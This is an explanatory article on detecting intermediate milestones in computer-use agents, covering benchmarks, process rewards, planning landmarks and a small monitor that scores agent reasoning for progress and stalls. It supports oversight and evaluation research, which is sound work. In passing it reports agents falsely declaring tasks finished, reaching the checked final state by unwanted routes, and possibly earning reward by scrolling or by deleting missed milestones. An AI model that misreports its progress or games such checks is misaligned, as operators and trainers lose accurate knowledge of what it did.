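# Milestone detection in computer-use agents: recognising intermediate progress for monitoring, evaluation and reward

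## Computer-use agents and why the final result says too little

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by looking at a graphical user interface (GUI) and clicking, typing and scrolling in it. Many researchers call it a GUI agent. Because it uses the same windows and menus as a person, nobody has to build a special connection to each program first, and it can work in obscure software that has no other interface. The agent is built on a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such models to developers for jobs like filling in forms or moving figures between programs.

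Milestone detection means recognising, during a run or afterwards, that an agent has achieved a meaningful part of its task. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice might have found the right invoice but not yet paid it. Finding the invoice is a subgoal, a part of the task that the agent has to achieve. A milestone is the point in the run at which the agent has verifiably achieved a subgoal.

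Researchers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check of the result. Three come up often. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole desktop, with 369 tasks in real applications on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) covers phones, with 116 tasks across 20 Android apps and names, dates and other details that change from run to run.

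### One run, step by step

A run begins with an instruction in ordinary language. In the worked example in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the instruction is to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model acts on the computer only through a surrounding program, the harness, which sends it the instruction and a screenshot. Partway through the cat task, the model replies with a sentence of stated reasoning (it will open the web browser to find a picture), a left click at specific pixel coordinates, and a request for a new screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and sends the image to the model, which then replies again.

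A step is one such cycle of observation, reasoning and action. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every screen, every piece of stated reasoning and every action. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes essentially the same loop. Both companies' models can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so the number of steps in a run may differ considerably from the number of actions (or "tool calls").

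Some agents receive the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot. This is a text description of the interface, which operating systems and browsers provide mainly for screen readers and similar aids. Zhou and colleagues explain that it lists each element with its role, text and properties. For example, a coloured rectangle in the screenshot might be listed in the tree as a button with the text "Add to Cart", and the agent can click on it by its number without working out its coordinates.

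Neither the picture nor the tree contains everything. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a course on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from an observation, which may leave things out. The agent receives an observation o₁ and takes an action a₁, which moves the computer from state s₁ to state s₂. The agent then receives only the observation o₂. For example, a screenshot can show a correct spreadsheet that the program has not yet saved to disk. A detector that works from the trajectory lacks the same information as the agent.

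*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning from several real runs. In one, the agent has to align the first textbox on slide 3 of a presentation to the right, on slide 4 to the centre and on slide 5 to the left. It waits for the program to settle, clicks on slide 3, selects the text, opens the Format menu and then the Align Text submenu, and at the sixth step chooses "Right". At every step it describes what is on the screen and what it plans to do next. The reasoning at step six only announces the click, so checking whether the text moved requires the next screenshot.

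A run ends when the model stops issuing actions or the harness reaches its step limit. In OSWorld, the agent ends the run with a special action, DONE to declare the task finished or FAIL to declare it impossible. This declaration is weak evidence, because Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and Wei and colleagues found that a fair share of small models' failed runs end with the agent declaring the task done.

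### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Benchmarks therefore use a script to inspect the machine after the run, rather than relying on the agent's own report. The script checks, for example, whether a file exists, what the cells of a spreadsheet contain or whether a message is in the phone's database. Each condition that earns part of the score is a checkpoint. Some scripts give partial credit. For example, one AndroidWorld task is to turn on WiFi and open a certain app, and each of the two steps earns half a point. Most runs on these benchmarks, though, are scored either 1 or 0.

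Evaluators had good reasons to judge only the final result. Older test sets compared each action with a recording of a person doing the task. Xie and colleagues objected that this penalised agents for correct solutions that differed from the recording. Checking the final state lets the agent take any route that works, and on short tasks it misses little.

Computer-use tasks have become longer. A run on the original OSWorld takes about 30 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 318 tool calls per task on the new version, at one call per step. Agents have also become much better at the older tasks. In the original OSWorld tests, the best agent succeeded on 12.24% of tasks and people on 72.36%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the leading agents were above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later release of the original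 benchmark.

Take an invented task of moderate length. A user asks the agent to put the northern region's sales for last quarter on a slide for the board. The work has ten subgoals, and each depends on the one before:

1. find the email from the accounts department;
2. save its attachment;
3. open the attachment as a spreadsheet;
4. filter the rows to the northern region;
5. add up the sales for each month;
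6. draw a bar chart of the totals;
7. paste the chart into slide 4 of the board presentation;
8. correct the title of the slide;
9. export the presentation as a PDF;
10. put the PDF in the shared folder.

The script looks for the PDF in the shared folder and checks the chart on slide 4. In run A the agent searches the wrong mailbox, never finds the email and gives up after 25 steps. In run B it completes the first eight subgoals, then saves a second copy of the presentation instead of exporting a PDF, and declares the task finished after 120 steps. The shared folder is empty both times, so both runs score 0. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast between a failure at the first subgoal and one at the ninth to argue against scoring by final results alone.

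From the user's point of view, both zeros are fair because neither run produced the PDF. But the two runs need different fixes. Run A went wrong in a mail search, and run B went wrong in a file menu, with nearly all of the work done and usable. A pass can also hide problems. A third run might deliver the right PDF after sixty wasted steps, or after deleting the original email, and the script would still give it full marks. Wang and colleagues worry about this more as agents get stronger, because a strong agent is better at reaching the expected final state by a route that nobody wanted.

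Three people need more information than a final score of 0 gives them. One is the operator, who watches the run and can step in while it happens. The final result arrives too late to help with that. OpenAI advises developers to keep a human in the loop for purchases, destructive actions and anything hard to reverse, but a person can't sensibly read 300 screenshots to find the few that matter. The operator needs to know whether the agent is making progress, or is in a stall (repeating itself without progress) or silent drift (doing plausible-looking work that has already departed from the request).

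Final results make it hard for the evaluator to tell agents apart on long tasks. Suppose that one agent gets each subgoal right 90% of the time and another 80%, and that one failure ruins the run. On a task with ten subgoals, they pass about 35% and 11% of their runs (0.9¹⁰ and 0.8¹⁰). With thirty subgoals, the figures are about 4% and 0.1%. The agents' success rates per subgoal have not changed, but on a benchmark of a hundred or so long tasks the evaluator sees two scores near zero. Real subgoals are not independent, so the numbers are only illustrative, but pass rates do fall towards zero as tasks get longer.

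The trainer has to turn runs into lessons for the agent, and needs some vocabulary of its own.

### Policy, reward and credit

Trainers of agents often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. For a computer-use agent the policy is the model itself: the instruction and the recent screens go in, and a probability for each possible reply comes out. A reward is a number that the agent receives for what it did, and training adjusts the model so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. If the agent receives a reward r at each of T steps, the total for the trajectory is

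R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and the aim of training is to make this total as large as possible on average.

An outcome reward is zero at every step except the last, where it depends only on whether the whole task succeeded. A process reward also gives credit for individual steps or stages. If each of the ten subgoals in the sales example were worth 0.1, run A would score 0 and run B would score 0.8.

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does little of this. The trainer has the agent try the same task several times, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and applies the difference to the whole run. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every turn in a run then gets the same value, whether it helped or did harm.

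Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the sales task and one passes, so the average reward is 0.125. Every step of the successful run gets +0.875, including wasted steps. Every step of runs A and B gets −0.125, including the steps in run B that correctly found, filtered and charted the figures. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the sizes of these values but not the pattern.) If all eight attempts fail, the differences from the average are all zero, so the attempts provide no training signal, however far some of them got.

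The final result is even less informative when runs are long. Zhang's survey of the problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gives the example of a single wrong tool call at the third turn, which receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Another survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), describes the single reward at the end as becoming sparser and noisier per step as runs get longer.

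Process rewards could help, but they require a person or program to judge which steps deserve a reward, and that judgement is more likely to be wrong than a check for whether a PDF is in a folder. It can also be too simple. Zhong and colleagues note that one action may advance a subgoal while breaking a requirement of the task. For example, if the user had asked the agent to leave the original spreadsheet unchanged, filtering the rows in that file would advance the task but violate the user's instruction.

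### Counting a detector's mistakes

All three people could use a milestone detector, a model or rule that decides at each step whether the agent has just reached a milestone. To find out how good a detector is, a researcher compares its decisions with labels that people (or a stronger model) have given to the same steps. Here are invented counts for 200 steps, of which 10 are true milestones:

| | True milestone | Not a milestone |
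|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 6 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) |
| Detector does not fire | 4 (false negatives) | 184 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of detections that are right: 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of true milestones that the detector finds: 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

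which comes to about 55% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the worse of its two ingredients. A detector that fired at every single step would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The ordinary average of those is a respectable-looking 52.5%, but the F1 is under 10%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the more familiar measure, but it is unsuitable here because milestones are rare. Most steps in a run are scrolling, opening menus and waiting. The detector in the table is right on 190 of the 200 steps, an accuracy of 95%, but a detector that never fires would also be right on 190. Google's machine learning course advises against relying on accuracy whenever one class is rare.

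Many detectors produce a score and report a milestone when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to remove false detections but also to lose some true ones, so precision usually rises as recall falls. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. An operator who checks a false detection loses a minute, but a trainer who relies on one rewards the agent for work it did not do.

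## Deciding what counts as a milestone

Researchers have used at least four definitions of a milestone, each suited to what they wanted the detector for.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades finished runs and defines a milestone as a necessary intermediate state, such as reaching the camera preview or capturing the photo in a photo-taking task. To learn when a stronger model should check a cheap agent's work, Wei and colleagues had a language model mark the steps at which the agent made meaningful progress that could be verified from the record. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how web agents cope when the user changes the request partway through. To deliver each change at the same stage for every agent, it defines a milestone as an "inevitable semantic stage", one that any successful run must reach whatever the agent clicks on the way. In OSWorld-Pro, Wang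 and colleagues score agents on chains of subgoals, each separately checkable and dependent on the one before.

These definitions give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose that in the sales task the accounts department had also put its spreadsheet in the shared folder. An agent that finds the email has made verifiable progress, so a labeller following Wei and colleagues could mark this as a milestone. A labeller following Li and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues would have to reject it, because another agent could succeed without opening the mail program. Wang and colleagues also require that the subgoals not overlap and that together they cover everything the user asked for. A list can leave out one of the user's requirements even when every item on it is a necessary state.

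### Landmarks

Necessity has an exact definition in automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions from a formal description of a problem. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, use the term landmark for a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. They describe a task by a set of actions A, a set of facts I that are true at the start, and a set of goal facts G. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from I to a state in which all of G is true. A fact L is a landmark if

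for every plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, L is true after the actions a₁, …, aᵢ, for some i between 0 and n.

The value of i can differ from plan to plan. The running example uses toy blocks. One goal is to put block C on block A, but block D starts on top of C. Since the planner can only pick up a block with nothing on it, "C is clear" is a landmark, although it is not one of the goals.

Under this definition, facts that are true at the start count as landmarks (with i = 0), so "the computer is switched on" would be a landmark of every desktop task. A useful milestone must therefore also be something the agent brings about. If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because no valid plan exists as a counterexample. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the definition only makes sense for solvable tasks.

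Finding landmarks is also hard. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) notes that most landmark-finding programs therefore extract only some of the landmarks.

Landmarks are harder to identify on a real desktop, because nobody has a complete formal description of what an agent can do there. The writer of a milestone list has to estimate them, and the estimate depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that can only click and type has to open a spreadsheet in some program to read it. The agent in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) can also run Python, so it could read the same file without opening any window.

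### Five tests for a candidate

The definitions and the theory of landmarks suggest five tests for a proposed milestone: necessity, visibility, independence of the route, persistence and size.

A state is necessary if every successful run must bring it about. The practical test is to look for a successful run that skips the state. One such run shows that the state isn't necessary, but even many successful runs that reach it don't prove that it is.

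Whether a milestone is visible depends on the evidence available. Wei and colleagues gave their labelling model only the text of each step and told it not to invent details of the interface. Kumar and colleagues have a planner model write the milestone list before the run, and instruct it to use states that someone inspecting the machine could check without having watched the steps. A program that can read the disk can check "The spreadsheet is saved", but a model with only screenshots may not be able to. Neither can check "The agent has understood the request".

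A state that every successful run reaches cannot belong to one route, so any necessary milestone is also independent of the route. Route independence is still worth checking separately because it is mostly about wording and violations are easy to spot. A candidate that mentions a click, a menu or a shortcut is probably an instruction for one route. Zhang and colleagues exclude such actions from their milestones, along with states copied from a reference run.

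They also measured how much agents vary in when they reach the same stage. For each task, they divided the step at which the agent reached the first milestone by the number of steps it took to finish the initial request when nobody changed it. The average was 56.8%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. On the median task, the earliest and latest agents were 36.4 points apart, so the halfway point of a run is a poor substitute for a milestone.

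A landmark needs to be true only for a moment, but a milestone should hold for as long as something depends on it. A state the user asked for should last until the end of the run, and any other state should last until the agent has used it. For example, if the user asked for a photo, the camera preview can close once the agent has taken it, but the photo has to remain until the run ends.

Size has no exact rule, and researchers have settled it in different ways:

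- Wei and colleagues told their labelling model to keep milestones at least three steps apart and allowed it to mark only the final step of a run of five or six steps.
- Wang and colleagues allow one objective and one application per subgoal. This gave an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, with a range from 2 to 27, and agents took an average of 6.2 steps over each subgoal they completed.
- Kumar and colleagues suggest two or three milestones for a simple task and possibly more than six for a complex one, without padding the list or merging distinct outcomes.
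- Zhang and colleagues prefer an early stage to one that restates the whole request.

Spacing milestones at fixed intervals is convenient for a labeller but arbitrary. An agent can attach a file and send the email in consecutive steps, and both may be worth recording.

### Hard cases

The literature disagrees most clearly about whether an open menu counts as a milestone. Wei and colleagues give the open Align Text submenu in the slide-alignment run described earlier as an example of a milestone, reasoning that the agent has reached the exact command it needs. Kumar and colleagues rule out such states. Their planner prompt lists "the Insert menu is open" as a milestone to avoid and "the chart has been inserted" as the better version.

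Kumar and colleagues have the stronger argument here. The agent could align the text from a toolbar or with a keyboard shortcut, so the menu isn't necessary, and opening one menu is too small an achievement to count as a milestone. The label is less harmful than its explanation suggests, though, because the agent clicks "Right" at that same step. The milestone "The first textbox on slide 3 is aligned to the right" would fall at the same step or one later, and would give a verifier something worth checking.

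Scrolling to the right section is harder to judge. In another run from Wei and colleagues, an agent has to insert a table in the "Main Results" section of a report, and the labelled milestone is the step at which that heading comes into view. An agent could instead search for the heading or edit the file with a script, so scrolling fails the necessity and route criteria. An operator might still want to know about it, because it is the last chance to confirm that the agent is in the right place before it changes anything. It is a bad choice for a score or a reward, because an agent could earn credit just by scrolling.

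Sometimes an agent achieves a state and later undoes it. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that a planner needs to achieve each landmark only once, but they admit that this is not always justified. On a computer, the agent might set the right paper size and then lose it by resetting the page style. A detector that records only the first success would still mark the milestone as achieved. The remedy is to state how long the condition must hold and, if the user asked for that condition, to check it again at the end. Similarly, when an agent abandons an attempt and begins again, Wang and colleagues count only the subgoals completed in the final attempt. Some undoing is harmless, though. In the sales task, the agent can remove the filter from the rows once it has the monthly totals.

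A task with two valid routes needs a different remedy. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines a disjunctive landmark as a set of facts of which at least one must be true at some point in every valid plan. If the sales figures are in both an email and the shared folder, neither finding the email nor finding the file is necessary, but finding at least one of them is. It is often simpler to place the milestone where the routes meet, such as "the agent has the sales figures in view". Zhang and colleagues warn that common stages may be hard to find when successful runs are very diverse. A disjunctive milestone with ten alternatives is also a poor measure of progress.

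The necessity test breaks down when a subgoal is infeasible, for the same reason that every fact is a landmark of an unsolvable task. Wang and colleagues found subgoals that required a menu option that did not exist. They kept these tasks to see what agents would do, but they score agents only on the subgoals that people judged feasible. In their annotated runs, agents took an average of 18.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal they attempted, three times as many as on each subgoal they completed. A substitute counts only if it is a valid replacement. If the user's photo is missing, an agent that downloads the same original has arguably met the subgoal, but one that draws a new picture has not. The useful milestone in such a task is finding and reporting the obstacle.

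Finally, Zhang and colleagues require a milestone to hold for every outcome that correct work can produce. If no flights match a search, an agent that did everything correctly never reaches the milestone "A list of matching flights is on the screen". They would instead write that the agent has run the search with the requested criteria, whether or not anything matched. The wording has to include the criteria because a misspelt city name also gives an empty list. Where a page always has the same content, such as a government page on who can claim child benefit, they accept the simpler wording that the information is on display.

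Even a carefully worded milestone leaves some doubt about when it was reached. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two people checked the timing of 30 milestones declared by the model that judged the runs. One considered 90% of them correctly timed and the other 76.7%. They disagreed mainly about cases close to the boundary between one stage and the next.

### One task worked through

The table task from OSWorld is a good exercise because the instruction is short and there are many ways to complete it. The report the user is writing is open in LibreOffice Writer, and the experiment results are in a spreadsheet called expe-results.xlsx. The agent has to take GPT-4's results from the spreadsheet and insert them as a table in the "Main Results" section. In the run that Wei and colleagues print, the agent starts with the report and scrolls until section 5.2, "Main Results", appears at step 7,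 before it has opened the spreadsheet.

Here is a poor list of milestones for this task:

| Candidate | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent knows which results the user wants | Neither the screen nor the disk can confirm it. |
| The agent scrolls to section 5.2 | This is one route among several, and scrolling changes nothing in the report. |
| The clipboard holds GPT-4's results | The agent could type the figures instead, and a screenshot does not show the clipboard. |
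| The Insert menu is open | The agent could paste a table without it, and opening a menu is too small an achievement. |
| The report contains a table | A table in any section would do, including one that was there at the start. |
| The report is finished | This is vague, and at best it restates the whole task. |

"The report contains a table" is too lenient, though it is the most tempting of these milestones because a table is visible and every successful run produces one. Li and colleagues have a reviewing model check for leniency, among other problems, before they accept a set of milestones.

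A better list has four items:

1. GPT-4's results from expe-results.xlsx are in view, on the screen or in the output of a script.
2. The "Main Results" section contains a new table.
3. The table gives GPT-4's results as they appear in the spreadsheet, and no other model's.
4. The report file on disk contains the finished table.

Item 1 passes on necessity because the figures have to come from that file and the wording does not require a particular program. The results only have to stay in view until the agent has used them. Item 1 is the weakest of the four because the agent may not copy the right row even when it is on the screen, but item 3 covers that risk.

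Any correct final report satisfies items 2 and 3, and a verifier can check them from a screenshot of the section and one of the spreadsheet. An agent that copies the rows and pastes them as a table reaches both at once, while one that makes an empty table and types in the figures may reach item 2 many steps before item 3. Keeping the items separate works for both routes, though a labeller who insisted on three steps between milestones would sometimes have to merge them.

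The user never mentions saving, so item 4 is debatable. But the work would be lost if the program closed, and Kumar and colleagues warn their planner that unsaved work scores zero on the benchmark. They also ask for a final milestone in which the open window matches the saved file. This makes sense for an agent that can edit files by script, because a program with the document already open will not show the change until someone reloads it. Checking item 4 properly requires access to the disk.

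"The rest of the report is unchanged" does not belong on the list of milestones, although the user expects it. It is already true before the agent starts, so the agent can break it but not achieve it. An agent could reach all four milestones and still delete the introduction, so requirements of this kind need their own check throughout the run.

### Where the list comes from

A person who knows the software can write the list of milestones by hand, and can try the task on the real machine first. This is the best way to capture what a user would take for granted, such as saving the file. But it is slow, and a person who has only ever used one route may treat that route as necessary. Hand-written lists make most sense for a benchmark, where many agents attempt the same tasks.

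A language model can instead break the instruction into subgoals. This takes seconds, works for new tasks, and produces the list before the run begins. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to do this for their benchmark, asking for subgoals that each had a single objective and were either done or not done. People then corrected the results, following guidelines that covered the likely errors: subgoals unrelated to the goal, invented requirements, duplicates, missing subgoals, and subgoals in the wrong order.

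A model that sees only the instruction also has to guess what is on the machine. Kumar and colleagues reduce the guessing by having another model inspect the machine, without changing anything, and pass its notes to the planner. The planner can still make errors of judgement. In one of their document-editing tasks, it assumed a style that the user's task did not call for, and the agent carried out the plan faithfully. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1, while the same agent scored 0.99 with corrected content. A detector that measured progress against the faulty plan could have reported steady progress even though the document was wrong.

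If a task already has a checking script, the script's conditions can serve as milestones. Each condition affects the score, and a program can test it without a judge. AndroidWorld's WiFi task, for example, gives half a point for each of two conditions, which can serve as two milestones. But most scripts check only the final state, so the sales task's script would supply no milestone for the email or the monthly totals. A script may also be stricter or more lenient than the user, and ordinary users' requests don't come with one.

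One way to estimate landmarks from experience is to collect several successful runs and keep the states they all share. This finds intermediate stages that a script omits, and it bases judgements about necessity on evidence rather than intuition. However, successful runs can share an unnecessary state by coincidence. Suppose having the Format menu open is unnecessary but occurs in 80% of successful runs. If the runs are independent, this state will appear in all of a sample of five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and in all of a sample of twenty only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Runs from a single agent are not independent, because an agent tends to repeat the same choices, so the sample should include different agents. The method also cannot be used for a task that no agent has yet completed.

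The last option is to pick out milestones afterwards, from the run being judged. Li and colleagues do this with a model they call the Selector. For each milestone, it gives a step number, the change that should have happened at that step, and why the task requires it. The Selector can adapt to whatever route the agent took and point to specific screenshots as evidence.

A list of milestones selected from what the agent did can omit steps the agent skipped. If the agent never saved the report, for example, there is no saving step to select, and everything on the list may look fine. Li and colleagues therefore add a second model that reviews the list for missing requirements, including a check that the final state persists, and sends it back for revision. Because the lists also differ from run to run, they are acceptable for deciding whether one run succeeded but can't be used to directly compare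 how many milestones two agents reached.

For a benchmark, having a model draft the milestones and a person correct them is probably the best value. An operator monitoring new requests has to rely on a list made from the instruction, preferably after checking the machine's current state. Choosing milestones after the run works for grading finished runs, provided that something other than the run determines what the task required.

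### Fixed order and partial order

A list may also specify which milestones must come before others. Planning research distinguishes several kinds of order. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, define natural, necessary and greedy-necessary orders, which hold in every plan. Hoffmann and colleagues also define reasonable orders, which are advisable but not required. The examples below come from the sales task and assume that the figures are available only in the email and the agent works only through the interface.

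| A comes before B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Whenever B is true, A was true at some earlier point. | The agent finds the email before the chart is on the slide. |
| Necessary | Every time B becomes true, A was true immediately before. | The presentation is open just before the chart appears on slide 4. |
| Greedy-necessary | The first time B becomes true, A was true immediately before. | The email is open just before the attachment first reaches the disk. If the agent later deletes the file, it can restore it from the bin without the email. |
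| Reasonable | An agent that achieves B first will have to undo B to achieve A, and then achieve B again. | The agent corrects the slide's title before it exports the PDF. |

The milestones in most tasks are partially ordered, meaning that some depend on others and some pairs can come in either order. In the table task, an agent can look up GPT-4's results before or after it creates the table, but it must do both before the table can contain the right figures. Chan and colleagues handle this by keeping the landmarks in a graph, and their planner may aim for any landmark whose predecessors it has already achieved.

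Wang and colleagues used subgoals with a fixed order and left out tasks whose subgoals did not depend on the ones before them, such as opening a video and then an unrelated document. This makes progress easy to express as a single position in a chain, and a judge only has to consider the current subgoal and the next one.

The drawback is that real work seldom forms a perfect chain. One of their published examples has 13 subgoals, covering a workbook, a written report and a presentation for a quarterly business review. Adding the chart to the workbook is the third subgoal and creating the report is the fourth, but an agent could write the report first. A judge who expects the listed order could misread a sensible run. In the sales task, too, the agent could correct the slide's title at any time before the export. It is safer to record only the ordering that the task requires.

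Even a correct order does not make it wise to pursue each milestone as directly as possible. Chan and colleagues point out that a planner can achieve one landmark in a way that puts a later one, or the goal itself, out of reach. For example, an agent could isolate the northern region's rows by deleting all the others from the only copy of the spreadsheet, when the next slide needs the southern figures. Their remedy is to choose each action by a weighted sum,

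α × (value for the next landmark) + (1 − α) × (value for the final goal)

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the planner considers only the next landmark. The method beat a standard planner in five of six test domains, but the best value of α varied from problem to problem.

### When the user changes the goal

All of this assumes the request stays the same, but users often change their minds once they see results. Zhang and colleagues built 181 web tasks around three kinds of change. A user looking for a daytime flight might add a requirement ("only nonstop flights"), replace one ("an overnight flight instead"), or replace one on a condition (overnight is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more). In the conditional case, the agent has to check the prices to determine which kind of flight to look for.

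Each milestone in these tasks depends only on what the user has said so far. If the user's next change will be "only nonstop flights", the milestone before it cannot require nonstop flights, because the agent has not yet received that request. The same rule is fair outside this benchmark. If a milestone was correct when the agent reached it, the record should still show it as achieved under the old request, even if a new request makes it irrelevant.

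Which milestones still count depends on the change. Suppose the user in the sales task asks for the southern region instead after the agent has drawn the chart. The email, the attachment and the open spreadsheet are still useful, but the agent has to redo the filter, the totals and the chart. If the user only asks for a second chart, the existing milestones all still count and the list gets longer.

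Some evidence supports keeping what still applies. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of handling a change, using one model on a subset of their tasks. When the agent carried on with the new message added to the old ones, it satisfied 64.7% of the requirements on average. When they merged all the instructions into one updated request and left the browser as it was, the agent satisfied 71.8% and needed fewer steps. When they reset the browser, it satisfied only 58.6%, or 52.5% if they also rewrote the request. They did not test milestone lists directly, but the losses after a reset suggest that much of the earlier work was still useful.

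The list then has to be updated, and Kumar and colleagues let the agent do this during the run. It can add milestones, reword those it has not reached, and delete later ones it no longer needs, but it cannot edit those it has completed. This is practical for an agent organising its own work but unsuitable for scoring or reward, because the agent could delete a milestone it had failed to reach. For scoring or reward, the process that produced the original list should update it from the user's new request.

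## Detecting milestones from recent steps and the task description

Even with a list of milestones, an operator needs something that checks at every step whether the agent has reached one. A large model could do this, but calling it at each step would use up much of the saving from running a cheap agent. In April 2026 Wei and colleagues published a much cheaper detector, the Milestone Monitor, a small text classifier that runs after every step. It learned from labelled runs how an agent tends to write when it makes progress, and it has no list of milestones. When it flags a possible milestone, a stronger model checks whether the agent achieved something. A companion classifier, the Stuck Monitor, detects stalls.

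### What the detector reads

At step t the agent produces a piece of stated reasoning, r_t, and an action, a_t. The detector receives a window of the last K of these pairs:

w_t = {(r_{t−K+1}, a_{t−K+1}), …, (r_t, a_t)}

In the trained version K is 6, so the window holds the current step and up to five before it. The two classifiers turn this into scores between 0 and 1,

milestone score = M(u, w_t)
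stall score = S(w_t)

where u is the task description. The Milestone Monitor fires when its score reaches a threshold.

In the run where the agent has to insert GPT-4's results into a report, for example, the window at step 7 covers steps 2 to 7. At each step from 2 to 6, the agent writes that it still has to find the "Main Results" section, and at step 7 it writes that it can now see the section. A text classifier can learn to recognise that change.

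The milestone score depends on u because progress depends on the goal. If an agent writes that it has opened the March invoice, that is progress for a user who wants the invoice paid but a detour for one who wants larger text on a slide. A stall is usually obvious without knowing the task. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the agent spends steps 44 to 49 moving between cells A4 and A5 of a spreadsheet without entering anything, and writes several times that it keeps clicking without success. But an agent deleting twenty emails one by one also repeats itself, and the task description would show that it should. Wei and colleagues did not measure how much the description helps either classifier.

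The detector's input excludes screenshots to limit computation. The agent has already written the text, so assembling the window of recent steps takes almost no extra computation, and the same format works for any agent that states its reasoning.

The short window limits the information available to the detector. Six steps cover about one typical subgoal in OSWorld-Pro, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. By step 13 of the report task, the window no longer includes step 7. If the agent scrolled back to the same heading, the detector would have no record of the earlier milestone and might well count it again. Wei and colleagues do not compare window lengths, so it is unclear how much a longer window would help.

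### Labels and training

To get training data, Wei and colleagues generated random tasks, had an agent attempt them and collected 300 trajectories. GPT-5.2 read the text of each trajectory five times, each time listing the milestones according to the labelling rules described in the previous section. A step became a positive example if at least three of the five passes marked it and a negative example if none did. They excluded steps with one or two marks.

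Suppose GPT-5.2 has a 30% chance of marking a borderline step on each pass. Under this rule, the step has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being labelled negative because no pass marks it, a 16% chance of being labelled positive because at least three do, and a 67% chance of being dropped. Without the exclusion, many such steps would have entered the training data with a largely arbitrary label. The rule is stricter about negatives, which need all five passes to agree, than about positives, which need only three.

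The classifier is ModernBERT-base, a language model with 149 million parameters. The agent it was trained to follow, EvoCUA-8B, has roughly fifty times as many. ModernBERT-base is an encoder, so it turns text into numbers and does not write text. Wei and colleagues added a final layer that converts those numbers into a score, and trained the whole model for five passes through the data. It accepts up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of input.

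Milestones are rare, so a classifier could get a low training error by almost never reporting one. Wei and colleagues therefore weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. If about 7% of steps are milestones, as the next calculation suggests, an error on a milestone counts about thirteen times as much as an error on any other step.

This weighting also inflates the scores. If q is the real probability that a step is a milestone, a perfectly trained classifier would give it a score p such that

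p / (1 − p) = 13 × q / (1 − q)

A step with a 7% chance of being a milestone would then score about 0.5. An operator who wanted alarms only when a milestone was more likely than not would need a threshold of about 0.93. Wei and colleagues call the scores calibrated, which normally means that scores match real probabilities, but do not mention correcting for the weighting. They recommend choosing the threshold by trading task success against cost and delay, but do not report the threshold they used or the one behind their accuracy figures.

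### What the accuracy figures mean

Wei and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. For comparison, they report how well separate GPT-5.2 labelling runs agreed with each other. The last column below shows the share of steps that must be positive for the other figures to be consistent, and is not from their paper.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share of positive steps |
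|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone Monitor | 94.1% | 59.4% | 64.9% | 62.0% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.2 against itself, milestones | 94.3% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.1% | about 12% |
| Stuck Monitor | 93.9% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | about 36% |
| GPT-5.2 against itself, stalls | 96.5% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% | about 24% |

The implied share, or base rate, follows from the definitions. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and b the base rate. For each true milestone, the detector misses 1 − R on average and raises R(1 − P)/P false alarms. All its errors are of one kind or the other, so

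1 − A = b × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For the Milestone Monitor, 0.059 = b × (0.351 + 0.444), so b ≈ 0.074. A detector that never reported a milestone would therefore be right on about 93% of steps, only about 1.5 percentage points below the Milestone Monitor's 94.1%.

Precision and recall are more useful. A run of 25 steps would contain 1.9 milestones on average. The detector would raise about two alarms, of which about 1.2 would be right, and it would miss about a third of the milestones. Alarms raised at random steps would be right only 7% of the time. But about two in five of the detector's alarms would still be wrong, so the system has a stronger model check each one.

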